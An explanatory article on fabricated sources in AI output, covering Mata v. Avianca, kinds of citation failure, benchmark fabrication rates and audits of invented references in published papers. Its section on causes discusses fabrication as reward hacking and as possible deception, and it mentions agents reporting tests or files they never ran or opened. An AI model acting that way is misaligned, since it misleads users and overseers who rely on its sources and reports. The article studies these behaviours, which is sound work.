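# Fabricated sources in the output of AI models: causes, evidence and remedies

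## What is a fabricated source?

A fabricated source is a paper, court case, quotation, record or other piece of evidence that an AI model presents as real but that does not exist. The best-known example comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline. In March 2023, lawyers in the case filed a brief in a New York federal court citing judicial decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge sanctioned the lawyers, who had kept standing by the decisions after the court asked to see them (Castel, 2023, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*).

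Fabricated sources are one kind of "hallucination", the general term for plausible but false model output. That word is confusing because people mean different things by it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, reports that one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases and statutes, while another meant any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. The rival firm LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but meant only that the links lead to real documents, regardless of what those documents say.

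### How a model comes to write a citation

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces a reference the same way, with a surname, initials, year, title, journal and page numbers that each fit the preceding text. Once a cardiologist's surname is on the page, for example, a cardiology title becomes more probable. No step checks the reference against a catalogue, so the finished string will look like a reference whether or not the paper exists.

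Everything a model can recall is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, a stage called pre-training that produces a base model. A base model for text can continue a passage plausibly but has not been trained as an assistant. Although it has no documents to consult, it can often reproduce a string that appeared many times in its training data, so it tends to get the details of a famous paper right.

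Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the bibliographic entries of 931 papers. With web search on, the models got 92.7% of the fields (author, year, pages and so on) right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 papers, all but one of them popular, and still got 85.1% of the fields right. This is recall from memory at its best, since the model had every chance to learn most of these papers.

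Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it to imitate example answers, optimise it towards answers that people prefer, and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that meet some standard. A base model given a question may continue with more questions, whereas an assistant answers it and will usually supply five references if the user asks for five. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found at least one citation in 5.3% of the answers from the base version of OLMo-2, an open model, and in 76.3% of those from its finished assistant version.

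In retrieval, a search system finds texts that bear on the question and gives them to the model, which can then answer from them instead of from memory. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. Asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a system with retrieval looks up the case and reads off the date rather than relying on what the model absorbed in training.

Both halves of the process can still go wrong. When the same researchers asked the tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther. Deep research agents search the web over many steps and then write a report with citations. They repeat this process dozens of times in one task, which gives them more chances both to find the right document and to misuse it.

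### Kinds of source failure

The clearest kind of fabricated source is a work that is entirely invented. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 66 of 100 faulty citations this way. The detection company GPTZero had found the citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One of the 66 credited "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in a real engineering journal, with volume and page numbers. Two others still had template text, such as "Firstname Lastname" in place of the author's name.

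Often, though, some of the details in a fabricated reference are real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes real author names attached to fictitious titles. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) uses the term "chimeric reference" for a citation whose elements are each plausible, and partly taken from real publications, but together describe a publication that does not exist. For example, one survey paper cited "ContrastiveMix", by Lin, Chen and Liu, on understanding spoken language. The real ContrastiveMix is by Do, Lee and Hwang, and is about searching for documents across languages. In İlter's audit of 50 survey papers, chimeric references outnumbered completely untraceable works by nine to four.

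Some fabricated references carry an identifier that belongs to another work. Identifiers include the permanent codes that publishers and archives give papers, and the docket numbers and volume-and-page citations used for court cases. The invented decision at the centre of the *Mata* brief, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had the docket number of an immigration-style suit against the US Attorney General and a page citation that leads to a third case, *J.D. v. Azar*. A reader who looks up either one and finds a genuine document may well stop checking. İlter found a variant in which the identifier is correct but other details are wrong. A citation of the paper "Self-Refine" had the right archive number, but its list of authors was invented and its title had extra words at the end. Looking up the identifier in such a case seems to confirm the reference.

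A metadata error is much milder. The citation identifies a real work but gets a detail such as the year or venue wrong, as human authors have always done. Under Naboulsi's rule, a real work cited with the wrong year or venue counts as real, but a real title with a different work's authors counts as fabricated, because nobody published the work it describes. This rule settles most cases, but one of Ansari's 100 citations is harder to classify. It named a real paper, "MuSR", but left out two of its authors, added someone who didn't write it and gave the wrong conference. İlter would probably count it as a metadata error, since that category covers references that still point to an identifiable work and only alter the title or an author's name.

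A misgrounded citation points to a real work, and its details may be correct, but the work does not support the claim. For example, the made-up *Varghese* opinion cited *In re Rimstat* on how bankruptcy pauses other lawsuits, but *Rimstat* is a real decision about sanctions for attorney misconduct. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than outright invention, since a reader has to open the source and understand it to notice the error.

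An invented quotation is a fabricated source even when it is attributed to a real one. *Varghese* also contains such a quotation, a passage on the purpose of an aviation treaty attributed to a genuine Supreme Court decision in which it does not appear.

The last kind is the invented document or tool result. When the court in *Mata* demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers handed over excerpts that ChatGPT had written. An AI agent can do something similar by reporting a test it never ran or the contents of a file it never opened. But a wrong number in an agent's report is not always invented. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found 53 claims whose numbers lacked support. In 47 of these, the number was in the agent's own files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. That is more like a misgrounded citation than a made-up result. The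 available evidence did not show that the other six were fabricated either, since some might have been real calculations that the agent never saved.

### One claim in five versions

For example, aspirin started within a day of a suspected heart attack lowers the risk of death over the following weeks. The ISIS-2 trial, published in *The Lancet* in 1988, showed this in 17,187 patients. The table gives five things a model might write about this claim. The paper by Harrowgate and Lindmoor and the quotation are both invented for this example.

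| Claim | Source offered | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False: early aspirin does nothing for survival | None | No source to check | No source to check | Factual error |
| True | Harrowgate and Lindmoor, "Aspirin in the First Day", *Annals of Coronary Practice*, 2004 | No | It cannot | Fabricated reference |
| True | ISIS-2, *The Lancet*, 1998 | Yes, but the year is 1988 | Yes | Metadata error |
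| True | Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, *The Lancet*, 1994 | Yes | No, it tested a cholesterol drug | Misgrounded citation |
| True | ISIS-2, with the words "every hour without aspirin costs lives" | The paper does, the sentence does not | The paper does, the sentence cannot | Invented quotation |

Whether a claim is true and whether its source is real are separate questions. A reader who checks only whether the claim is true will accept four of these examples and reject the one that contains no bad source. A reader who checks only whether the cited paper exists will catch Harrowgate and Lindmoor and may notice the wrong year, but will miss the cholesterol trial and the quotation. A model could also support the false claim with an invented paper or with a misreading of the real ISIS-2 report.

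Magesh and colleagues use a legal version of the same exercise. The statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it comes with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, misgrounded if the citation is to *Miranda v. Arizona*, and ungrounded if it has no citation. They call the ungrounded answer incomplete and do not count it as a hallucination, because it asserts nothing false. A model that has no source can therefore abstain, which here means stating the claim and admitting that it cannot supply a reference.

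Auditors disagree about the misdated version. Naboulsi would call the citation real. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for citation-checking software, compares five fields (title, authors, identifier, venue and year) and labels a reference "fake" if any of them does not match, although its rules allow some leeway on names and on papers that first appeared as preprints. By contrast, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, counts an incomplete reference as hallucinated only if it contains details that are verifiably made up.

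Naboulsi's main measure counts an answer as fabricated if any citation in it is non-existent or misgrounded, so the cholesterol trial would count. Two audits of the same reference list can report very different rates of "fake citations" without either having made a mistake.

### What a citation adds to a claim

The reader of the Harrowgate and Lindmoor version ends up believing something true about aspirin, but the model has also falsely claimed that the cited evidence exists and that the reader can inspect it. Naser makes a similar point about published papers, where a phantom citation is an "implicit declaration" that somebody obtained the result and that it supports the author's case. With the real trial report, a doctor could find out what dose the patients took and how large the benefit was, or decide that the trial was a poor guide to treating a particular patient. A doctor can do none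 of this with an invented paper, which still gives the impression that someone has done the research.

Checking whether a cited source exists is separate from checking whether it supports the claim, which requires reading it. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, point out that the existence check requires no judgement about the cited work's merit or its relevance to the text. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise note that bibliographic details are among the few kinds of model output with a definite right answer in an outside record, which makes errors in them easier to identify than most hallucinations.

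A failed search does not prove that a work does not exist, so the check still requires judgment. Academic indexes do not cover American case law, for instance, so Naboulsi used a dedicated legal database and recorded a case with no match there as unverifiable, not as fabricated. İlter had to correct an earlier estimate after most of the supposedly fabricated works turned out to be real works that faulty software had failed to find.

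### The question and the rival answers

Whether inventing a source is a failure of honesty, distinct from ordinary factual error, depends largely on why models do it. If it is a failure of honesty, it may need its own training, evaluation and oversight. There are four main explanations for why models invent sources.

On the missing-knowledge account, the model has no suitable reference in memory and produces the most plausible-looking substitute.

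According to the incentive account, models fabricate sources because training and testing reward answers that look well sourced, or reward guessing over admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the second argument about errors in general. On this account, fabrication is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measured proxy while doing worse on what the proxy is meant to represent.

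According to the instruction-following account, a model fabricates citations because the user asks for them. Castel described ChatGPT's response to demands for more cases in a similar way, writing that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

On the deception account, something inside the model registers that the source is not real, and the model presents it as real anyway.

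## How often do models invent references when asked for them?

How often models invent references depends mostly on what they have to work from. When researchers asked 26 models to supply biomedical references from memory, more than half of the answers named a paper that does not seem to exist. The share was about a third for the models released in 2026. Between 3% and 13% of the links cited by systems that search the web probably never existed. Models that pick from a list of real papers almost never add an invented one.

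### The first counts

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers like those set in first-year writing courses at American universities. The topics included Stonehenge, Brexit and the health effects of e-cigarettes, and the prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. The researchers looked up the 636 references in the 84 papers using search engines, library catalogues and publishers' websites. They counted a reference as real if they found a work with roughly the same title and authors, even if the citation gave the wrong journal. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its 222 references and GPT-4 invented 18% of its 414.

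Most of the invented articles looked plausible because part of the citation was true. Only 2% named a journal that does not exist. Both models did badly on book chapters, inventing 70% of those they cited, though they cited only 33 in all. One paper written by GPT-3.5 came with a note that its bibliography entries were samples and "not meant to represent actual sources".

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that other experiments between 2023 and 2025 found rates from 19.9% to 91.4%. Because these experiments used different models and different requests, they could not show which models invented references more often. Researchers had to give many models the same test to find that out.

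### Many models, one test

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models from 13 companies for references in 40 fields of computer science. Some models kept breaking the required format, so the team could extract only 331,809 of the 375,440 references it expected. Its software searched for each title in academic databases and on the web, and marked a reference as invalid if it found no title at least 90% similar. Half of the references were marked invalid, with rates ranging from 14.2% for DeepSeek's model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The team checked 400 of these invalid references by hand and found that the software had been right about 392.

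The prompt in this benchmark required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, with no explanations or apologies, and forbade an empty list. A model that could recall only six suitable papers therefore had to invent the rest or disobey the prompt. Xu and colleagues describe the rates as a controlled baseline and warn against reading them as an estimate for ordinary use.

Naser asked ten models for at least eight papers on each of 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and told them to cite only papers they were confident exist. Other prompts supplied a list of papers and asked the model to choose from it. Naser's software compared the resulting 69,557 citations with three databases and gave each a match score out of 100, based on title, authors and year. Any citation that scored under 80 counted as hallucinated. By this measure, hallucination rates ranged from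 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These figures probably greatly overstate how many works were invented. Of the failed citations, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had an AI model with web search look up 75 citations from that band, and it classified 71 as real. If the whole band counts as real, the range falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the rate over all ten models falls from 41.7% to about 17%.

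The audit also had a control condition of 3,030 prompts that asked for explanations and told the models not to cite anything. None of the answers contained a citation. Naser concludes that the request to cite causes fabrication, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction. A better control would not mention citations, and Naboulsi's study of citation cues in post-trained models is more relevant to whether asking for citations causes fabrication.

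Naser's most practical result is that agreement between models can be used to filter out invented references. When only one model produced a given title, the databases contained a match 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for two models and 95.6% for three or more. Repeating a prompt has a similar effect. Titles that appeared in just one of three runs of the same model matched 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles that appeared at least twice. Xu and colleagues also found that real references recurred across runs far more than invented ones. This is probably because models have memorized many of the same well-known papers but generate each invented one more or less independently.

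The filter also discards real papers that only one model named. These will tend to be obscure papers, which a researcher is least likely to know already. The supplied lists may make the result look better than it is, because models that choose from the same list of real papers will often agree.

### Larger and newer models

Naser left out the largest models and those built for long reasoning, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, so the audit mostly describes small and mid-sized models. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested a wider range. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it in full without web search. Of 24,518 answers, 55.4% gave a title that the researchers could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. The rates ran from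 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model from Mistral. For the five models first released in 2026, the combined rate was 35.3%.

For every developer with models of several sizes in the test, the smallest model named the fewest verifiable papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash named verifiable papers in 13.1% of its answers, compared with 34.6% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Claude Opus 4.8 had a low rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, explaining that it could not supply reliable details. Of the references it did name, it invented 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined, invented only 13.0% and named a verifiable paper in 76.6% of its answers, compared with at most 38% for Opus 4.8. Declining spared users many invented references, but the references Opus 4.8 did offer were no more trustworthy than Sonnet 4.5's.

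This test was probably harder than ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was itself a fabricated one from the published literature, and some of those passages may have no real paper that fits well. When the models gave a fabricated reference, it was usually a new one rather than the published fabrication.

GPT-5.5 did considerably better on an easier task. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave the model the title, authors and abstract of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. It answered once at low reasoning effort and once at high, again without search. Out of almost 40,000 references, the researchers found no acceptable match for 12.4% at low effort and 6.8% at high effort. Some of those may be real works missing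 from the indexes. A further 8% to 9% matched a record only loosely, and some of these may also be invented.

The model could cite any relevant papers, which probably helped because it could stick to ones it could recall well. Neither audit includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may well have lower rates.

### Systems with documents to work from

Showing a model real papers to cite eliminates nearly all invented references. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models each cited about ten papers at a time from 30 described in the prompt. For every model, no more than 1.2% of citations on average matched none of the papers shown. The figure was 0.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, which invented a fifth of the references it gave from memory.

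Systems with web search fall somewhere in between, because they can find real pages and still invent a URL. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cited in answers to 100 research questions. The eight models with a search tool and two deep research agents cited 23,269 links in total.

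The researchers' software requested each page and, if it got an error, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They counted a dead link as hallucinated if it had no saved copy, since a saved copy shows that the link once led to a real page. The share of hallucinated links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. The share of all dead links, including those with saved copies, ranged from 5.4% to 18.5%.

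Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because the software left out pages that refused its request. But the archive has never saved every page on the web, so some of the links they counted as hallucinated probably pointed to real pages it had missed. That error raises the rates by an unknown amount.

Whether dead links have archived copies gives some idea of how a system produced them. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had archived copies, so the agent had probably found those through an out-of-date search index. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models had archived copies, which suggests that these models sometimes wrote addresses without retrieving anything. The four models cited only 1,421 links in total, though, so this evidence is weaker.

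Across the two deep research agents, 10.7% of cited links were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% across the eight search models. Nearly all of this difference comes from Google's agent, so the gap doesn't show that deep research itself makes things worse. Google's agent cited about 113 links per question, and 13.3% of them were hallucinated, or around 15 invented addresses per report. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search models.

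Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a short program that requests a page and checks the archive if the page is missing. They let three models call it while answering 435 questions, to test their own links and replace the bad ones. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These results are slightly too optimistic. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because websites block automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 such links from an earlier run in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same holds here, one or two links in every hundred are dead in addition to those the tool caught. The tool also needs a capable model. In an early trial, GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its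 final links failed. Even a working link shows only that the page exists.

### What raises the rate

Models invent a larger share of references on obscure subjects than on familiar ones. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews, each with at least 20 citations, on three mental disorders. It invented 4 of 68 references on major depression (6%), 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder (28%) and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder (29%), which has the smallest research literature of the three.

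For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered only digital treatments. For binge eating, the model invented 11 of 24 references in the digital treatments review, clearly worse than 6 of 36 in the overview. The other two disorders showed no significant difference. There was only one review of each kind for each disorder, so a single bad run could have changed these numbers a lot.

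Fabrication rates also differed by field in the larger audits. Naser found a rate of 26.6% for AI and language processing and 50.1% for structural engineering, where more of the work is behind paywalls. Xu and colleagues found 28.8% for computational linguistics and 80.2% for digital libraries. Some of the gap may come from the databases used to check the references, since a database that covers a field poorly will miss more of its real papers.

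Recent work is also harder for models to cite. All ten of Naser's models did worse when the prompt asked for advances from 2020 to 2025 than when it asked for the most important papers on a topic. The size of the difference is unclear, because Naser's rates for the two prompts, 74.1% and 55.0%, are both higher than the 41.7% for the whole audit. Answers in which models chose from supplied lists may have lowered the overall figure, but the paper does not report them separately.

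Xu and colleagues found that models had invented 27.6% of the references they dated 2000 and 98.8% of those they dated 2025. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the years come from the models' own output, and a model that tends to put recent dates on invented references would produce the same pattern. The models in that benchmark were also released in 2025 or shortly before, so their training data can have included very few papers from that year.

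Asking for more references does not seem to raise the share that a model invents. Xu and colleagues compared requests for 10, 20 and 30 references and found no consistent effect, although a list of 30 will still contain about three times as many invented references as a list of 10. Letting a model give fewer references may matter more. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the lowest rates of invented references and also gave roughly half as many citations as the other models. Naser suggests that they may have left out papers for which their confidence was low.

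### Why the rates do not form a ranking

In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, which required a fixed number of references on topics across computer science, 50.9% of GPT-5's references were invalid. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that the default consumer version of ChatGPT-5 invented 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) in answers based on clinical guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons. This second test covered only a few medical subjects, on which experts had already gathered the literature.

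Even the order of the models can change between benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick appear in both big 2026 benchmarks. Xu and colleagues report a fabrication rate for Llama more than three times DeepSeek's, 45.8% against 14.2%. In Naser's audit the rates are closer, at 33.5% for Llama and 28.9% for DeepSeek, and under the looser matching rule Llama's rate is slightly lower, at 11.8% against 14.0%.

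| Audit | What the models had to supply | What counted against them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | At least five sources for a student paper | No work found with roughly the same title and authors | 18% and 55% |
| Xu and colleagues | Exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in a field | No title found that was at least 90% similar | 14% to 95% |
| Naser | At least eight papers on a topic, or a choice from a list | A match score under 80 out of 100 | 11% to 57% |
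| Topaz and colleagues | The one reference missing from a passage | No matching title in four indexes | 10% to 98% |
| Mobini and colleagues | 20 references relevant to a given paper | No record close enough in title and authors | 7% and 12% |
| Rao and colleagues | Links in an answer, after a web search | A dead link with no archived copy | 3% to 13% |

Studies also differ in how they treat references that are partly right. Topaz and colleagues count a reference as verifiable if the title and an identifier lead to the same real paper, even if the author list is wrong, as it was in nearly half of these cases. Requiring the right authors as well would have reduced the share of verifiable answers from 31% to about 16%.

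Comparisons within one audit are safer than comparisons between audits. GPT-4 did improve on GPT-3.5 in 2023, since Walters and Wilder gave both models the same prompts and applied the same rule to both. But the difference between GPT-4's 18% and the 35.3% for the models of 2026 doesn't show that models have got worse, because the tasks were different. GPT-4 could cite any source on popular topics, while the newer models had to fill one particular gap in a specialist text.

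## How many invented references reach published research?

Authors can remove references that a model invented before they publish, so the rates in controlled tests don't show how many end up in print. The great majority of published references are still real, but several large audits have found a steep rise in invented ones since 2024. The two largest audits of biomedical papers report rates that differ by a factor of about 65. The higher rate is probably closer to the truth, because the audit with the lower rate skipped the references most likely to be invented.

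### Counting the excess

For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

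The team's software looked up each title in two open databases of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic material, and re-read titles that the software had garbled. The team searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% of references that remained unmatched. A title passed this last test if Google Scholar held the paper or if at least three works had cited it, Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*.

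Such a search always misses some real works, for example because they appeared in an obscure journal or the citing author translated the title. The researchers therefore used the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the unmatched rate was fairly steady, as a baseline and counted only the later excess. For each month, a regression estimated how much more likely a reference was to be unmatched than in November 2022. It compared references to the same journal or conference over time, so that a shift towards poorly indexed journals would not be counted as invention. Multiplying the excess rate by that month's number of references gives an estimate of how many were invented, but does not identify them.

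By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The team estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in the whole of 2025, but this figure is less exact than it looks. The data stopped in August, so the researchers extended a growth curve to December. In addition, nearly two thirds of the August count comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a random 10% of papers and evidently scaled up the result.

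Software errors can ruin an audit like this. İlter first estimated that 17% of citations in the 50 survey papers led to no source, but the corrected fabrication rate is 0.14%. The first version read the reference lists from PDFs, where lost spaces joined real identifiers to the text after them, and it missed all 13 actual fabrications. Zhao's team also took 13 million arXiv references from PDFs, but subtracting the baseline removes such errors as long as they are no more common than before 2023. As a further check, eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the share they judged non-existent broadly matched the regression estimate.

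### Checking references one at a time

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, whose group also ran the 26-model test of biomedical references, published the other large audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covers almost 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central made available between January 2023 and February 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, the group kept only references with a PubMed identifier (the number PubMed gives each article it lists), which left 97.1 million of 125.6 million.

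CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the remaining steps. Software fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. When the two differed, it filtered out likely false alarms and searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The group classified the reference as having a wrong identifier if any of the four had the work, and as fabricated if none did.

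They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. It reached one in 277 in early 2026, based on data through mid-February.

Of the references the software flagged as fabricated, 91% were fabricated. According to Practical Neurology, the group did not estimate how many fabrications the software missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch for *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

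### Why the two audits disagree

The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabricated references, about 0.004% of those it checked, while Zhao's team estimated 0.27% for the same archive. Different dates explain part of this 65-fold gap. The 0.004% is an average that includes 2023, when invented references were rare, whereas the 0.27% is for August 2025. For the end of 2025, the *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013%, which reduces the gap to about 20-fold.

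The requirement for a PubMed identifier probably explains most of what remains. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed record, so a reference to it could enter the audit only with another paper's identifier. Linardon and colleagues found a similar mismatch with DOIs, which are publishers' permanent codes. Of 33 invented references for which GPT-4o had supplied a DOI, 21 had codes that led to real but unrelated articles. Publishers' software may also attach the identifier of a similar paper. But the audit excluded invented references that had no PubMed identifier.

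The excluded references could plausibly account for the whole difference. They make up 23% of the total, so the two audits' results would match if a little over 1% of them were invented in late 2025. The rate would have to be higher if many of them point to websites and reports, which Zhao's team left out. Even so, 1% is below the rate the team found on SSRN.

The audits are also prone to different errors. The *Lancet* audit had to establish that each reference was fabricated, and its filters will have missed some that were. Zhao's estimate could be too high if real works became harder to find after 2022 for some reason the regression doesn't account for. It could also be too low, because it counts a reference with a real title and invented authors as real.

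A third estimate suggests that the *Lancet* figure is too low. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports an analysis by *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI. They screened about 4,000 publications from 2025, from five large publishers and across all subjects. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample, about seven times the *Lancet* audit's rate for 2025, and it excludes any invented references in the publications they didn't check by hand. Some of the difference may come from the wider range of subjects. If the rate holds for all of the year's roughly seven million scholarly publications, more than 110,000 contain an invalid reference.

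### Conference papers

Computer science conferences have higher rates. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. Their software picked out references that seemed to cite arXiv or these conferences and flagged those without a closely matching title in the databases. The researchers then checked the 2,950 papers with flagged references by hand. They counted a reference as invented if they could not find the work, or if at least two key details, such as the authors and the venue, matched no reliable source.

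The number of papers with an invented reference rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.6%), and the share reached 3.7% at EMNLP in late 2025. Checking the flagged papers by hand was important, because only one in ten contained an invented reference. *Testing Our Foundations* found a similar pattern in computing education, where 30 of 464 suspicious references were fabricated, all of them in the proceedings and journals of 2025 and 2026.

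*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) audited the references in papers from three large AI conferences and the security conference USENIX Security. A reference failed if the work didn't exist, or if the title was real but the author list was substantially wrong. Usually less than 1% of references failed, but about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two failures. Some award-winning papers also contained failed references.

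These results depend on RefChecker, software that sometimes flags real references. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested it on 104 references. It caught 32 of the 33 bad ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. The false-alarm rate in the conference audit must have been much lower, or the audit would have flagged far more than 1% of references, but some of those it labeled "likely hallucinated" are probably real.

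### What gets past moderators and reviewers

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% had one or two. The other 9% account for between 18% and 37% of the fabricated references. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the auditors checked were made up. Zhao's team likewise found a much larger increase in papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched than in papers with at least half unmatched (3.6 versus 0.1 percentage points on arXiv).

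A false entry among 40 good ones is hard to notice, and few people look for it. ArXiv's moderators screen submissions but don't systematically check the references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found a much higher rate of invented references in them, 2.2% by August 2025, probably because careless references tend to come with other faults. Even so, the team estimates that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed moderation.

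Peer review removes few invented references from the papers that journals accept. Zhao's team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. The head of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in publications, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. Both findings can be true because journals also keep invented references out of print by rejecting manuscripts, and Zhao's team followed only preprints that journals accepted.

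### Is AI the cause?

The timing suggests that AI is behind the increase. In all four of Zhao's collections, the unmatched rate was roughly flat until late 2022 and rose fastest from mid-2024. The *Lancet* paper attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. That can't be the whole explanation, because preprints show the same delay and don't have to wait for a journal. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* suggests that the later spread of AI tools that search for papers and add citations automatically may be responsible.

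Invented references are also more common where the writing looks AI-assisted. Zhao's team ran an AI-text detector on 127,182 arXiv abstracts and compared the results with the rate of invented references in each subfield. The correlation was 0.44, so differences in apparent AI use account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. A different detection method gave a correlation of 0.36, and the link also held across individual papers. But authors can use AI to polish an abstract without using it to find references, and authors in a hurry may be more likely both to use AI and to skip checking their references.

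The *Lancet* paper mentions paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, as another possible cause. It identifies two researchers at the centre of 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. Paper mills may well have contributed, but they existed before 2022 and may now use language models. The typical affected paper also doesn't fit this explanation, because it has only one or two bad references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of these are probably honest mistakes by authors who didn't check what an AI tool gave them.

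Changes in which journals the databases cover could also produce a false rise. Zhao's team guarded against this by comparing references to the same venues over time, excluding preprints that PubMed Central had begun to include, and repeating the SSRN analysis on social science papers alone. The rise remained, and it also appears in the hand-checked conference papers, where gaps in a database matter much less.

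People can invent references without AI, though this seems rare. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, say they know of no reported cases. But Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a non-existent work listed on Google Scholar with 43 citations, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021. Those papers are poor and their dates may be wrong, but careless copying could have produced the reference before ChatGPT existed.

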